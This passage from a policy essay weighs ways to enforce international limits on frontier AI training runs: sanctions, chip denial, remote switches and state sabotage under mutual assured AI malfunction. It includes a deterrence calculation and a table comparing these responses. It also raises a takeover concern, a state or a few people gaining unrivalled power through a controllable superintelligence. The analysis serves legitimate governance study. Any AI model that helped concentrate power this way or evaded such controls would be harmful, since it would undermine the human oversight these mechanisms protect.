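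Cutting off chip supplies would be even less effective if the United States were the violator. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle withhold chips, memory and chipmaking machines, but they rely on American military protection, and their companies use American technology that Washington could withhold in return. In either country, a ban on new chips would not affect those already in the data centre, so the 100-day run would continue.

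### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter one another without an agreement. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. If one state tried to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb the data centres.

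Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals already have the means and the motive for this. They want governments to make the threat more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and putting large data centres away from cities. The plan does not depend on votes, inspectors or a rival's goodwill. Sabotage can also be cheaper and easier to deny than an air strike. A computer worm, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

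The critics include the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. One objection is that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the threatened response comes after it. Sabotage would have to come before a rival gained a decisive lead, when nobody could be sure whether the rival's project would succeed or how close it was to succeeding.

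Suppose a government thinks that losing the AI race would be as bad as a war with its rival. Attacking the rival's AI project has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it and a 20 per cent chance of starting a war. The attack makes sense only if the government thinks the project has more than a 40 per cent chance of defeating it. At 40 per cent, an attack would reduce the chance of defeat by 20 percentage points, which only equals the risk of war. If the rival protects its data centres and cuts the attack's chance of success to 20 per cent, the benefit would only equal that risk even if the project were certain to succeed. A rival that can do this calculation may doubt the threat and continue.

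The numbers are invented, and a covert cyberattack might carry much less risk of war. It might also achieve less, because engineers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere. Fear of sabotage could also lead governments to hide their projects, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites likewise left inspectors knowing less about its nuclear programme.

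The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes similar measures, called "Protective Actions", but sets rules for them. It would define the forbidden activity, list steps to try before an attack, and require the attacker to say when it would stop. These rules could make the threat clearer, but the decision to attack would be just as dangerous.

### How quickly each response could work

The run in the example lasts 100 days, and other governments would need some of that time to discover it. The estimates below assume they have good evidence by day 30.

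| Response | Main costs to those who impose it | Likely effect before day 100 | If a great power is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council sanctions | Lost trade | None if the accused state sits on the Council | It can veto them |
| Ruling under a protocol | Legal and diplomatic effort | Probably none | It can ignore the ruling |
| Exclusion from markets | Lost AI services, retaliation | Possible loss of sales | It can retaliate |
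| Denial of chips | Lost sales for chip and equipment makers | Almost none | It has chips already, and perhaps its own supply |
| Remote switches | Exposure to the same power over their own chips | Could stop the run | It may never agree to install them |
| Sabotage or attack | Risk of escalation and war | Could delay the run | It can strike back |

Losing access to markets and chips would mostly affect what the company did after the run. The threat of these sanctions could still deter the run, as in the repeated game, if the government expected to lose more than it gained. It would fail if the finished model brought a lasting lead. Both sanctions are therefore better suited to enforcing duties such as testing and audits, because a breach of those duties rarely gives a country a decisive advantage and other members have time to respond.

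### If the enforcers abused their power

An inspectorate strong enough to stop a forbidden project could also serve the interests of whoever controlled it. American intelligence used inspectors in Iraq to spy on the government, so a state that refused access might be worried about spying rather than hiding a breach. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China change its terms for every member by agreeing between themselves. Other governments could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

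The draft forbids states from using a Protective Action to seize territory or change a government. The Council would review each action and could punish a state whose action was unnecessary or disproportionate. But that decision would also need consensus, so China and the United States could each veto a judgment against themselves. A smaller state that either of them had attacked without good reason would have no effective remedy.

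The surveillance would reach individuals as well as governments. Scher and colleagues want states to track where certain AI researchers work, and American and Chinese officials could interview those researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. An authoritarian government could use these records to watch or intimidate scientists for other reasons. A democratic government could also go too far, since the draft would ban publishing and teaching some research.

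Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers, but they consider the alternative worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power. The argument is strong if such a system is close, but if it is decades away or impossible, people would live under the surveillance for little benefit.

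Dividing the powers would reduce the danger. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* assigns political decisions, scientific advice, monitoring and dispute settlement to separate bodies. A member that wanted to misuse an inspection would then have to influence more than one body. Finke recommends an initial fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. An expiry date would force governments to justify the powers again, though he warns that companies could prepare for it by building up their capacity to train larger models.

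A government could abuse market conditions in a different way, by failing a foreign developer in order to protect its own. World Trade Organization judges dealt with a similar problem in 1998, when they ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, because the United States had applied it unfairly. In 2001 they accepted a revised version. But the organisation's appeal body stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. An AI market agreement would therefore need its own court or arbitrators, and its largest members would have to accept rulings against themselves.
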